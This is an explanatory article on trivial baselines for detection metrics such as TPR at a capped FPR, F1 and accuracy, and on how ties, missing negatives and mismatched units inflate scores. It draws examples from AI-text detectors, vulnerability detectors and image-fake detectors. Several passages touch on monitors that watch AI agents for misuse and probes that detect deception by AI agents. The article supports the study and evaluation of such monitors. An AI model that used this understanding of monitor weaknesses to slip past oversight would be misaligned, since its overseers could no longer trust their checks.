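# Trivial baselines for detection and screening metrics

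## Detection rates, thresholds and what a detector scores with no information

A detector is a procedure that decides whether to flag an item, such as an essay that a language model may have written, a piece of code that may contain a security flaw, a mammogram, or the log of an AI agent's work on a computer. Researchers measure a detector by running it on a test set, which contains items whose true status they know, and scoring its hits and mistakes. A trivial baseline is a detector that makes no real attempt at the task. It might flag everything, flag at random, or ignore the item it is supposed to judge. Any serious detector has to score higher than such a baseline.

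A detector that flags everything catches every target but also raises a false alarm on every non-target. To guard against this, evaluators in many fields report detection rates under a cap, meaning the share of targets that a detector catches while flagging no more than, say, 1% of everything else. Flagging everything gives a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the cap should rule it out. Trivial baselines have nevertheless beaten serious detectors in published evaluations, including capped ones. The arithmetic of the cap is sound, so when a trivial baseline wins under it, some part of the measurement has failed, and an evaluator can find which part.

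### Scores, thresholds and counts

A positive is an item that has the property the detector screens for, and a negative is an item that lacks it. When detecting AI-written text, machine-written documents are positives and human-written documents are negatives. Prevalence (p) is the share of items that are positive.

Most detectors give each item a score, with higher scores for items that look more like positives, and flag every item whose score reaches a chosen threshold. EPFL's *Evaluating a classifier*, a university course page, treats the threshold as a choice about the application rather than the model, since lowering it catches more positives and raises more false alarms without changing the scores.

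At any one threshold, each item falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is a positive that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a negative that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a negative that it lets pass. Three ratios follow from the counts:

- true-positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives that the detector flags;
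- false-positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negatives that it flags;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that are correct.

TPR is also called recall or sensitivity. Instead of FPR, medical writers usually report specificity (the true-negative rate), which equals 1 − FPR. The flag rate r is the share of all items that the detector flags, correctly or not.

TPR depends only on the positives and FPR only on the negatives, so neither changes when the mix of the two changes. Precision does change. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation:

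precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

With TPR and FPR fixed, precision falls towards zero as positives become rare.

A detector's operating point is the pair (FPR, TPR) it reaches at one threshold. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative (Fawcett, 2003, *ROC Graphs*). A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

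TPR at fixed FPR uses a single point on the curve instead. The evaluator chooses a maximum FPR, such as 1%, sets the threshold so that the FPR doesn't exceed it, and reports the TPR at that threshold. With 900 negatives, a 1% maximum allows nine false alarms, so the evaluator sets the threshold just above the tenth-highest negative score and counts the positives that reach it.

### Why evaluators moved to low false-positive rates

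Most people who attend a cancer screening are healthy, and most students wrote their own essays. Because screening covers so many negatives, even a small FPR can produce many false positives. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* sets a lower requirement for a screening test's sensitivity, with 60–80% as an example, than for its specificity, which should be 98% or more when few of the people tested are ill. Otherwise, too many healthy people face anxiety and invasive follow-up, and unnecessary examinations overburden the health system.

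Computer security researchers encountered the same problem early. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of intrusion-detection rules, credits Axelsson with showing that when intrusions are very rare, even a detector that is highly accurate per record produces mostly false alerts. It also cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or roughly two to thirteen a day, were true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation.

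In machine learning, the case against average scores came from work on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined a simple attack that guesses "member" whenever the model's error on an example is low. On an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. It recognised non-members well but could not confidently identify members. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was zero, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

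In their hypothetical comparison, one attack identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while another is right with probability 50.05% on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. The area under the ROC curve has a related weakness. It averages over all false-positive rates, and more than half of the total comes from rates above 50%, which no practical attacker would use.

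Detectors of AI-written text have shown the same gap. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught fewer than 20% of machine-written texts at a 1% FPR. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, uses TPR at 1% FPR as its main metric because a false alarm falsely accuses a human writer. The cap on FPR varies with the consequences of a false alarm. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) allow an FPR of up to 10% when they test monitors that watch AI agents for misuse, and treat that figure as an auditing budget. They reject the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, because misuse is much rarer in real use than in a benchmark built to study it.

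### Detectors with no information

A degenerate baseline is a detector that uses no information about the property it screens for. The always-flag detector flags every item, which puts it at (1, 1) on the ROC graph, and the never-flag detector flags none, which puts it at (0, 0). A random-flag detector flags each item with the same probability r. A constant-score detector gives every item the same score, so it flags either everything or nothing at any threshold. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn provides baselines of this kind through its *DummyClassifier*, which ignores the input features when making predictions.

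A blind baseline reads the test items but has no access to the model or signal under test. In membership inference, for example, it looks at the text but never queries the model whose training data is at issue. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, state that it should score an AUC of 50%, or equivalently a TPR equal to its FPR.

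That equality is easy to derive for the random-flag detector. Suppose a test set has P positives and N negatives. On average the detector flags r·P of the positives, so its expected TPR is r·P / P = r. It flags r·N of the negatives, so its expected FPR is r·N / N = r. Hence

TPR = FPR = r

at every prevalence and for every kind of item. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, prove the same for a detector that flags a fixed share of the test set, drawn at random: its expected TPR and FPR both equal that share, and its expected precision equals the prevalence. On the ROC graph, random flagging moves along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as r rises. A detector that flags 90% of items at random catches 90% of the positives and raises false alarms on 90% of the negatives.

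Now add a cap α on the FPR. Since the detector's FPR is r, the cap forces r ≤ α, and since its TPR is also r, the TPR cannot exceed α. The best it can do is to flag at exactly r = α, which gives

TPR at FPR α = α

The no-skill value of TPR under an FPR cap is the cap itself, so it is 1% under a 1% cap and 5% under a 5% cap. TPR equals FPR in expectation for any detector whose flags are statistically independent of the property, because positives and negatives have the same chance r of being flagged. Always-flag and never-flag are the cases r = 1 and r = 0. A constant-score detector has no operating point between them, so under a cap below 100% it must flag nothing. Fawcett's treatment of tied scores joins its two points with the diagonal, which is the expected performance if ties are broken at random.

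### A worked example

The table assumes a test set of 1,000 items, 100 positive and 900 negative, so p = 10%. The counts for the random-flag detector are averages over many runs. The last row represents a real detector that catches 60% of positives at an FPR of 1%.

| Detector | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-flag | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
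| Never-flag | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Random-flag, r = 1% | 1 | 99 | 9 | 891 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Real detector | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 60% | 1% | 87% |

With nine false alarms each, the real detector finds 60 of the 100 positives and the random-flag detector finds one. Always-flag finds all 100 but exceeds the false-alarm cap. Never-flag finds none, although it classifies 90% of the items correctly.

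The 87% precision applies only to this test set. If the same real detector screens a million items of which 1,000 are positive, it makes 600 hits and 9,990 false alarms, and its precision drops to under 6%. Lowering the FPR helps only up to a point. In a hypothetical calculation in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with only 0.1% of benign interactions still has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects to capped scores because they leave out how rare members usually are. The objection is fair, but it concerns how useful a detector will be in deployment, and a TPR of 60% at a 1% FPR still shows that the detector has information.

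### Conditions that a capped figure needs

It shows this only if the test meets five conditions. The simplest is that the test set contains negatives. The denominator of FPR is the number of negatives, so, as van de Bijl and colleagues note, FPR is undefined when there are none. A test set of only positives therefore has no FPR to cap, and a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score.

The negatives also have to resemble the positives in everything except the property being detected. Otherwise a detector can score well by picking up some other difference. Das and colleagues found this in WikiMIA, a membership-inference test set whose members came from Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and non-members from pages from after the start of 2023. A classifier that only counted words, without querying a model, reached a TPR of 94.7% at a 5% FPR. The no-skill value is 5%, and the best published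 attack reached 43.2%. The choice of negatives also affects the false-alarm rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector at a single threshold flagged 11.8% of benign agent runs but 38.7% of a harder class of negatives. For tests of defences against deception, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends pairing each attack with benign cases that share its urgency, appeal to authority or request for money.

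A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) must flag about 1% of the negatives in the test. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) checked this for nine AI-text detectors on held-out human documents, and the detectors flagged 1.1% of them on one dataset and 0.9% on another. The FPR can miss its target badly when a threshold is used on a different test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and set each threshold so that 5% of 2,500 held-out honest examples would exceed it. On a different test of honesty, one type of probe had an FPR between 0% and 7% on most of the larger models, but two types had FPRs between 20% and 97% on two small models. Without any calibration, a detector can behave almost like an always-flag baseline. In *Who Writes What* (2025), the text detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of human-written texts at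 a default threshold of 0.5.

Hits and false alarms should be counted in the same unit. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe for false statements by AI agents caught 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% FPR. The TPR is per run but the FPR is per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. A detector that flags 1% of turns at random would flag at least one turn in a 16-turn run with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The no-skill value for this figure is therefore near 15%, not 1%, which removes most of the probe's apparent lead over chance. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 suggests that it does carry a signal, but the TPR at a 1% FPR is a poor measure of that signal.

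Finally, the figure has to come from one run or an average over all runs, not the best of several. The random-flag detector in the worked example catches one positive on average, but about 37% of runs catch none and about 8% catch three or more. At a nominal FPR of 1%, the best of twenty runs will have a TPR of 3% or higher about four times in five.

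## Test sets on which flagging everything looks accurate

Many evaluations set no cap on false alarms and report accuracy, precision or F1 at a single threshold. On these metrics, the score of a detector that flags every item depends only on the fraction of test items that are positive. If most are positive, the detector looks good.

### What always-flag scores

Take a test set of M items with prevalence p. The always-flag detector has pM true positives, (1 − p)M false positives, and no false negatives or true negatives. Accuracy is the share of items that a detector classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / M. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Putting in the counts gives:

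- accuracy = pM / M = p;
- precision = pM / (pM + (1 − p)M) = p;
- recall = pM / pM = 1;
- F1 = 2pM / (2pM + (1 − p)M) = 2p / (1 + p).

The table compares these scores with those of the real detector from the earlier worked example, which catches 60% of positives at an FPR of 1%.

| Prevalence | Always-flag: accuracy and precision | Always-flag: recall | Always-flag: F1 | Real detector: accuracy | Real detector: F1 |
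|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 0.020 | 98.6% | 0.463 |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.182 | 95.1% | 0.710 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.667 | 79.5% | 0.745 |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 0.889 | 67.8% | 0.749 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 60.0% | 0.750 |

The always-flag baseline overtakes the real detector on F1 once about 60% of the items are positive, and on accuracy once about 71% are. Both detectors behave the same way throughout, and only the mix of items changes.

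A reader can check a published F1 score against the prevalence in the test set. Always-flag scores an F1 of F when the prevalence is F / (2 − F), so an F1 of 0.80 beats always-flag only if fewer than two thirds of the items are positive, and an F1 of 0.90 only if fewer than 82% are.

### The best score without looking at the items

Always-flag is not the strongest uninformed detector on every metric. At a prevalence of 1%, its accuracy is 1%, while never-flag's is 99%. The Dutch Draw baseline, which van de Bijl and colleagues introduced, determines which one to use for a given metric. A Dutch Draw classifier flags a randomly drawn share θ of the test set, and the baseline is the highest expected score that any θ can reach.

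For F1, the expected score is 2pθ / (p + θ). This rises with θ, so flagging everything is the best choice and gives a baseline of 2p / (1 + p). For accuracy, the expected score is pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ), which is linear in θ, so the maximum is at θ = 0 or θ = 1. The baseline is p if positives are the majority and 1 − p if they are not. Expected precision is p for every θ above zero. For recall, the baseline is a perfect score of 1, so recall alone is no evidence of skill.

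Other detectors could also ignore the items, for example by flagging every third one. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, proved that none of them has a higher expected score than the Dutch Draw if the metric does not depend on the order of the items and the test set has been shuffled. Without shuffling, a fixed list of answers that happened to match the labels would score perfectly.

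After shuffling, any fixed list with k flags has the same expected score as k flags placed at random. A detector that ignores its input produces each such list with some probability, so its expected score is a weighted average of the expected scores for k = 0 to M. That average cannot exceed the largest of these scores, and the Dutch Draw uses the k that gives it.

Trained models sometimes have a lower F1 than always-flag. Van de Bijl and colleagues tested several on heart-disease records from Cleveland. In the test set, 58% of patients were ill, which gives always-flag an F1 of 0.735. A decision tree averaged 0.727 and a nearest-neighbour model 0.710. Van de Bijl and colleagues conclude that the tree should not be used, but their other figures do not support so firm a conclusion. Both models classified 71% of patients correctly, compared with 58% for always-flag, and their TPRs exceeded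 their FPRs by 44 and 46 percentage points. The expected gap for an uninformed detector is zero, so both models had learned something about heart disease. Their F1 scores did not show this because always-flag scores so high at this prevalence.

### Rare positives and the never-flag detector

When positives are rare, never-flag is the baseline to beat on accuracy. The best-known case comes from meteorology. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, of the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike particular districts of the United States. His results were:

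| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right in 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 cases, so a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right in the other 2,752, or 98.2%.

Yet Finley had skill. He caught 55% of the tornadoes at an FPR of 2.6%. Had he placed his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he would have caught about two tornadoes instead of 28. Compared with never-flag, each correct flag removes one error and each false alarm adds one, so a detector beats never-flag on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct. Finley's precision was 28%, so his accuracy was lower than never-flag's. Similarly, a detector beats always-flag on accuracy only if more than half of the items it leaves unflagged are negatives. The episode prompted the philosopher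 Charles Sanders Peirce to propose a skill score on which never forecasting a tornado earns zero.

Modern image classifiers can also do worse than a trivial baseline. Van de Bijl and colleagues took six models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and treated each category as a separate detection task. Each task had 50 positives among 50,000 images, so never flagging an image was 99.9% accurate. Each model fell below that accuracy in 43 to 112 categories, and in 24 categories none of the six exceeded it.

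### Test sets made mostly of positives

Always-flag is the stronger baseline when positives are the majority. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) compares 36 detectors of AI-made and AI-altered images on 79 fakes and 21 real photographs. The fakes are deliberately hard, and include face swaps, stills from AI-generated video and real scenes retouched with a phone's AI editor. On this set, always-flag has an accuracy of 79% and an F1 of 158/179, or 0.883.

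One of the detectors was GLM-5.2, a general-purpose vision-language model prompted to judge each image. It flagged 71 of the 79 fakes and all 21 real photographs. Its accuracy was 71.0% and its F1 was 0.830, ranking it fifth of the 36 detectors on both scores. The eight images it passed as real were all fake, so it would have scored higher by flagging every image. Its answers are consistent with having no information about which images were fake, since a detector that flagged 92 of the 100 images at random would flag all 21 real ones about one time in seven.

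Only three of the 36 detectors beat always-flag on accuracy, and the same three beat it on F1. Two were commercial services with few false alarms. The third, an open-source model called dima806_ai_vs_real, reached 81% accuracy by flagging every image except two of the 21 real photographs.

Several more careful detectors ended up far below always-flag:

| Detector | Fakes flagged (of 79) | Real photographs flagged (of 21) | Accuracy | F1 |
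|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-flag | 79 | 21 | 79% | 0.883 |
| dima806_ai_vs_real | 79 | 19 | 81% | 0.893 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71 | 21 | 71% | 0.830 |
| Gemini | 41 | 1 | 61% | 0.678 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 0 | 49% | 0.523 |

Every image that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged was a fake, yet its accuracy was 22 points lower than GLM-5.2's. Claude usually ranked fakes above real photographs (AUC 0.791), while GLM-5.2's ranking was slightly worse than chance (AUC 0.470).

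Deshmukh and colleagues made the set unbalanced on purpose, published the always-flag scores, and ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which always-flag scores zero. GLM-5.2 came 33rd, and the researchers warn that anyone who saw only its accuracy or F1 would have taken it for a reasonable detector. The large share of fakes distorts accuracy and F1 but not TPR or FPR, and a reader who knows the split between real and fake can correct for the distortion.

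### A test set with no negatives

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) asked four language models whether functions written in C, C++ and Python contained a security vulnerability. Every function did, so the prevalence was 100%. Because the study concerned vulnerabilities that arise from how functions call one another, the models saw each function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it.

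Every function in the test was vulnerable. No false positive was possible, so precision was 1 whatever the models answered, and accuracy equaled recall. The F1 score reduces to 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. Gemini 3 Flash, which the paper highlights, had an F1 of at least 0.978 on C at a cost of $0.50 to $0.58 per configuration. Its best result on C was 0.997, when it flagged 314 of 316 functions shown on their own. A program that always prints "vulnerable" would score 1.0 at no cost. Even a coin flip would score about 0.67, close to the 0.675 that GPT-4.1 Mini got on C functions shown with the functions they call.

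Lira and colleagues disclose the test set's composition and explain, where they describe the metrics, that precision is 1 by construction. They note among the limitations that they cannot estimate the false-positive rate without negatives and that the results do not carry over to balanced data. The abstract gives the F1 figure without that qualification.

The missing negatives also affect the study's main comparison. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 Mini on 237 functions, both with and without the functions they call included in the prompt. Its recall was 74% without the called functions and 54% with them, which the researchers interpret as a loss of effectiveness. The model may instead have become less likely to flag any code, in which case its false alarms would also have fallen, but recall alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

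The study does contain evidence that the models had some information about the vulnerabilities. One of its evaluators graded 986 of the models' explanations against the public record of each vulnerability. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned full marks, which required identifying the correct type of flaw, location and root cause, in 93.6% of cases. A program that always answers "vulnerable" could not do that. But the researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training. The grading also doesn't show how often the models would describe an equally plausible flaw in safe code. The researchers could have tested this, because their dataset, ReposVul, stores each function both before and after its repair.

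### Capped miss rates and pairs of functions

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already built a test around repaired functions in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, which introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. They objected to accuracy because most code is safe, so a detector can score well by labeling every function "not vulnerable". They also objected to F1 because it combines missed vulnerabilities and false alarms into one score, although a tool that scans mostly safe code has to avoid false alarms above all.

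In the PrimeVul test set, 695 of 25,911 functions are vulnerable, so never flagging a function gives an accuracy of 97.3%. The PrimeVul paper reports results for five open models, each trained once on PrimeVul and once on an older dataset, BigVul. On the PrimeVul test set, all ten versions were slightly less accurate than never flagging, with accuracies between 96.6% and 97.3% after rounding. Flagging every function gives an F1 of only 0.052 on this test set, but four of the five models trained on BigVul scored even lower. One of these, StarCoder2, had an F1 of 0.683 on BigVul's test set and 0.031 on PrimeVul's.

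Ding and colleagues proposed two measures to replace accuracy and F1. The first, the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses (one minus the true positive rate) when its threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.5%. Lower is better, and flagging a random 0.5% of functions has an expected score of 99.5%.

The five models trained on PrimeVul had VD-S values between 88.8% and 91.5%. They missed about nine in ten vulnerabilities, which the PrimeVul paper considered useless in practice, but they still caught roughly 17 to 22 times as many as random flagging would. StarCoder2 trained on BigVul caught 3.2%, about six times the random rate, even though its F1 was below that of always-flag. These models date from 2024 or earlier and later ones are far more capable, but the scoring method remains useful.

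The second measure uses matched negatives. Ding and colleagues paired each vulnerable function with its patched version and kept only pairs that share at least 80% of their text. A detector judges both functions in a pair, which gives four possible outcomes. The last three columns give each trivial detector's expected share of pairs in each outcome.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Always-flag | Never-flag | Random-flag at rate r |
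|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (P-C) | flag | pass | 0 | 0 | r(1 − r) |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | flag | flag | 1 | 0 | r² |
| Both benign (P-B) | pass | pass | 0 | 1 | (1 − r)² |
| Reversed (P-R) | pass | flag | 0 | 0 | r(1 − r) |

On a test made of pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, flagging everything gives perfect recall but gets no pair right. *VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 435 PrimeVul pairs and found three trained detectors that did this or nearly did. CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, flagged all 870 functions after training on PrimeVul pairs. CodeT5 and LineVul flagged both functions in 434 pairs and neither in the remaining one. All three had a recall of at least 99.8% and got no pairs right.

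CodeBERT's failure did not show in its F1 score of 0.667, which was the second highest of the 13 and above those of three systems that used GPT-4o in several stages or as several cooperating agents. Only VulTriage, the paper's own method, scored higher, with 0.691. But VulTriage got 147 of the 435 pairs right, while CodeBERT got none. A second version of CodeBERT, trained on the full dataset, which is mostly safe code, went to the other extreme and passed both functions as safe in 386 pairs.

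| Method | Recall | FPR | F1 | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, trained on pairs | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeBERT, trained on the full data | 9.7% | 10.1% | 0.161 | 5 | 7 |
| VulTrial (GPT-4o agents) | 59.8% | 52.6% | 0.563 | 81 | 50 |
| VulTriage (GPT-4o) | 81.4% | 54.3% | 0.691 | 147 | 29 |

The number of correct pairs needs a baseline too. Randomly flagging half of the functions gets a quarter of all pairs right, or about 109 of the 435, and only VulTriage exceeded this. VulTrial got 81 right, but this does not mean its flags are uninformative, because it got 31 more pairs right than it reversed, while random flagging reverses as many as it gets right. The share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs equals TPR minus FPR, because TPR is the correct share plus the share of pairs in which both functions are flagged as vulnerable,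 and FPR is the reversed share plus that same share. Pair scoring does not limit false alarms. VulTriage still flagged 54% of the patched functions, which would rule it out under any cap of the kind that VD-S uses.

F1 separates detectors just as poorly on balanced sets without pairs. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 language models on 200 PrimeVul functions. The published figures are consistent with 104 of the functions being vulnerable, in which case flagging every function gives an F1 of 68.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% and GPT-5 scored 69.2%, although the same figures imply that Gemini flagged about 87% of the benign functions and GPT-5 about 36%.

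The way a test presents its pairs also changes the no-skill value. Gao and colleagues showed each model the vulnerable and patched versions together in one prompt. Because the two functions are nearly identical, a model can guess that exactly one is vulnerable and pick at random, which gets 50% of pairs right on average, compared with 25% for random guesses on each function separately. GPT-4.1 labelled 90.8% of the pairs correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still labelled both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs.

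## How tied scores, few negatives and miscounted units break a false-positive cap

Evaluators usually turn a 1% cap into a threshold by scoring the negatives, finding the 99th percentile of their scores, and flagging every item that scores above it. This can fail when many items share a score, when there are too few negatives to locate the top 1%, or when the percentile is computed over different units from the ones the detector flags.

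### One score for every item

Suppose a detector gives every item a score of 0.5. The threshold, set at the 99th percentile of the negatives' scores, is then also 0.5, and the result depends on whether the code flags scores equal to the threshold. If it does, it flags every item, and the results table lists a TPR of 100% at a 1% FPR. If it doesn't, it flags nothing and the TPR is zero.

The 100% figure is wrong because the threshold, set at the 99th percentile, flags all the negatives, not the 1% the evaluator assumed. Counting the flagged negatives after setting the threshold reveals the error.

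Evaluations that rank items have a similar weakness. In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found it in research on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. A test hides one entity in a true fact, and the model scores that entity alongside thousands of wrong ones. One common metric, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a perfect model scores 1. Some evaluations put the right answer first in the list before sorting and left tied items in their original order, so a model that gave every entity the same score would get a perfect MRR.

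Two published neural networks, ConvKB and CapsE, benefited from this. On average, CapsE gave 197 wrong entities the same score as the right one, and ConvKB did so for 125. Both networks have a step that replaces negative values with zero. It set around 90% of its inputs to zero, so different entities often got identical scores. The table shows each model's MRR under three ways of ordering tied entities. It includes RotatE, a method whose MRR does not depend on the order.

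| Model | Right answer first | Random order | Right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

With the right answer first, CapsE appears about 50% better than RotatE. In random order, its score is less than half of RotatE's.

Seven years later, the same fault turned up in research on recommending items to groups of people. Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, retrained five recent methods and compared their original scores with the exact average over all possible orders of the tied items. If *a* candidates score higher than the right one, and *b* candidates (including the right one) share its score, the chance that the right one lands in the top K is:

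max(0, min(K, a + b) − a) / b

For a tie at the top and K = 1, this is 1/b. On one dataset, a method called DHMAE ranked the right item first in 97.8% of tests, but an average of 5,524 items tied for first place. Breaking ties at random cut its hit rate to 0.02%. On the same dataset, ConsRec had almost no ties, and its hit rate fell only from 22.3% to 22.1%. On another dataset, random tie-breaking cut the hit rate of a method called ITR from 81.4% to 0.84%. ITR ranked 101 candidates in each test, so picking one at random would have been right 0.99% of the time.

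Software for evaluating detectors can make the same mistake. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examined ten programs that compute precision–recall curves. One, PerfMeas, keeps tied items in their input order and treats them as if they had different scores. If the input lists all the positives before the negatives, a constant-score detector appears to rank every positive above every negative. An evaluator can catch this by shuffling the items and rerunning the code. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) recommends such a test for recommender systems, along with reporting how often ties cross the cutoff.

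### Saturated scores and rating scales

Many real detectors have scores that cluster at the top of their range, though few give every item the same score. Neural networks often convert a raw output x into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Different inputs always give different outputs in exact arithmetic, but single-precision arithmetic gives exactly 1 for every input above about 17. Ma and Cheng identify an extra sigmoid as a central source of the ties in their study.

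Suppose 70% of positives and 3% of negatives have a score of exactly 1, the maximum. The 99th percentile of the negatives is then 1. Flagging scores at or above 1 gives a TPR of 70%. The results table would list this TPR at a 1% FPR, but the true FPR is 3%. Flagging only scores above 1 catches nothing. No threshold can produce an FPR of 1%, because the top 3% of negatives all have the same score.

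Language models used as judges produce tied scores because evaluators usually ask them for a whole number. A 1–10 scale allows ten thresholds plus the option of never flagging, so the judge has at most eleven operating points. If it gives a 10 to 4% of negatives, it cannot flag anything at an FPR below 4%.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often such judges tie. They had twelve models rate the answers in each pair separately, then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preference. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised this to 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. On a 1–10 scale, 27.1% were tied.

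These judges rated quality rather than screening for anything, but a detector with equally coarse scores would rarely have a threshold close to a 1% FPR. Girrbach and colleagues also tested finer scores. One method averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. On a 1–10 scale, this average usually picked the preferred answer at least as often as the plain rating did, even when ties in the plain ratings were broken at random. Another method asks the model whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, but these scores also clustered, mostly near 0 or 1.

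Some evaluators fix the cutoff in advance. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that another model had lied, and counted ratings of 8 or more as lies. A fixed cutoff avoids the problem with percentiles but does not hold the FPR at a chosen level, so the evaluator has to measure the resulting FPR and report it with the TPR.

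### A judge that answers yes or no

A judge with only two answers is the simplest case of a coarse score. Suppose it answers "yes" for 60 of 100 positives and 5 of 100 negatives. Its operating points, written as (FPR, TPR), are (0%, 0%) if the user flags nothing, (5%, 60%) if they flag every "yes", and (100%, 100%) if they flag everything. None of these points has an FPR of 1%, so the "TPR at 1% FPR" depends on how the evaluator assigns a value between the first two.

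| Reading | What the user would do | Reported TPR | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: best point at or below the cap | Flag nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Interpolated: random mixing | Flag one "yes" in five, at random | 12% | 1% |
| Nearest point that flags anything | Flag every "yes" | 60% | 5% |

Random mixing works because flagging each "yes" with probability 1/5 cuts both the TPR and the FPR to a fifth. For any cap α below the judge's FPR, the interpolated TPR is α × TPR / FPR, which here is 1% × 60 / 5 = 12%. On the ROC graph, this detector lies on the straight line from (0%, 0%) to (5%, 60%). *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* describes the same pattern in models that predict where species live. Coarse scores produce ties, and diagonal lines then connect some of the points on the curve.

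The strict reading follows the definition of the metric and is the best default, because it describes what the judge can do without modification. Its result of zero means the judge cannot meet the cap, although the judge's output plainly carries information about which items are positive. The strict reading can also change abruptly. If the judge had flagged one negative instead of five, the strict TPR would have been 60%.

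The interpolated 12% is defensible if the evaluator labels it as interpolated and users could accept a random choice among the "yes" answers. Comparing it with the no-skill value of 1% is also fair, because the random-flag detector relies on chance in the same way. But a university could hardly choose at random which suspected students to accuse.

The 60% figure is not the TPR at a 1% FPR, because the judge's FPR is 5%. It is also not the point nearest the cap, since (0%, 0%) is closer. Code returns 60% only if it leaves out the (0%, 0%) point or takes the first point at or above the cap. The clearest way to report this judge is with both measured rates, a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 5%.

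Common software leaves part of this choice to the user. The scikit-learn function *roc_curve* flags scores at or above each threshold and returns the operating points, starting with an infinite threshold that flags nothing. For the yes/no judge it returns the three points above, and the answer is 0%, 12% or 60% depending on how the evaluator's code uses them. For a constant score, it returns only (0%, 0%) and (100%, 100%). A strict reading then gives 0%, interpolation gives the no-skill value of 1%, and taking the first point at or above the cap gives 100%.

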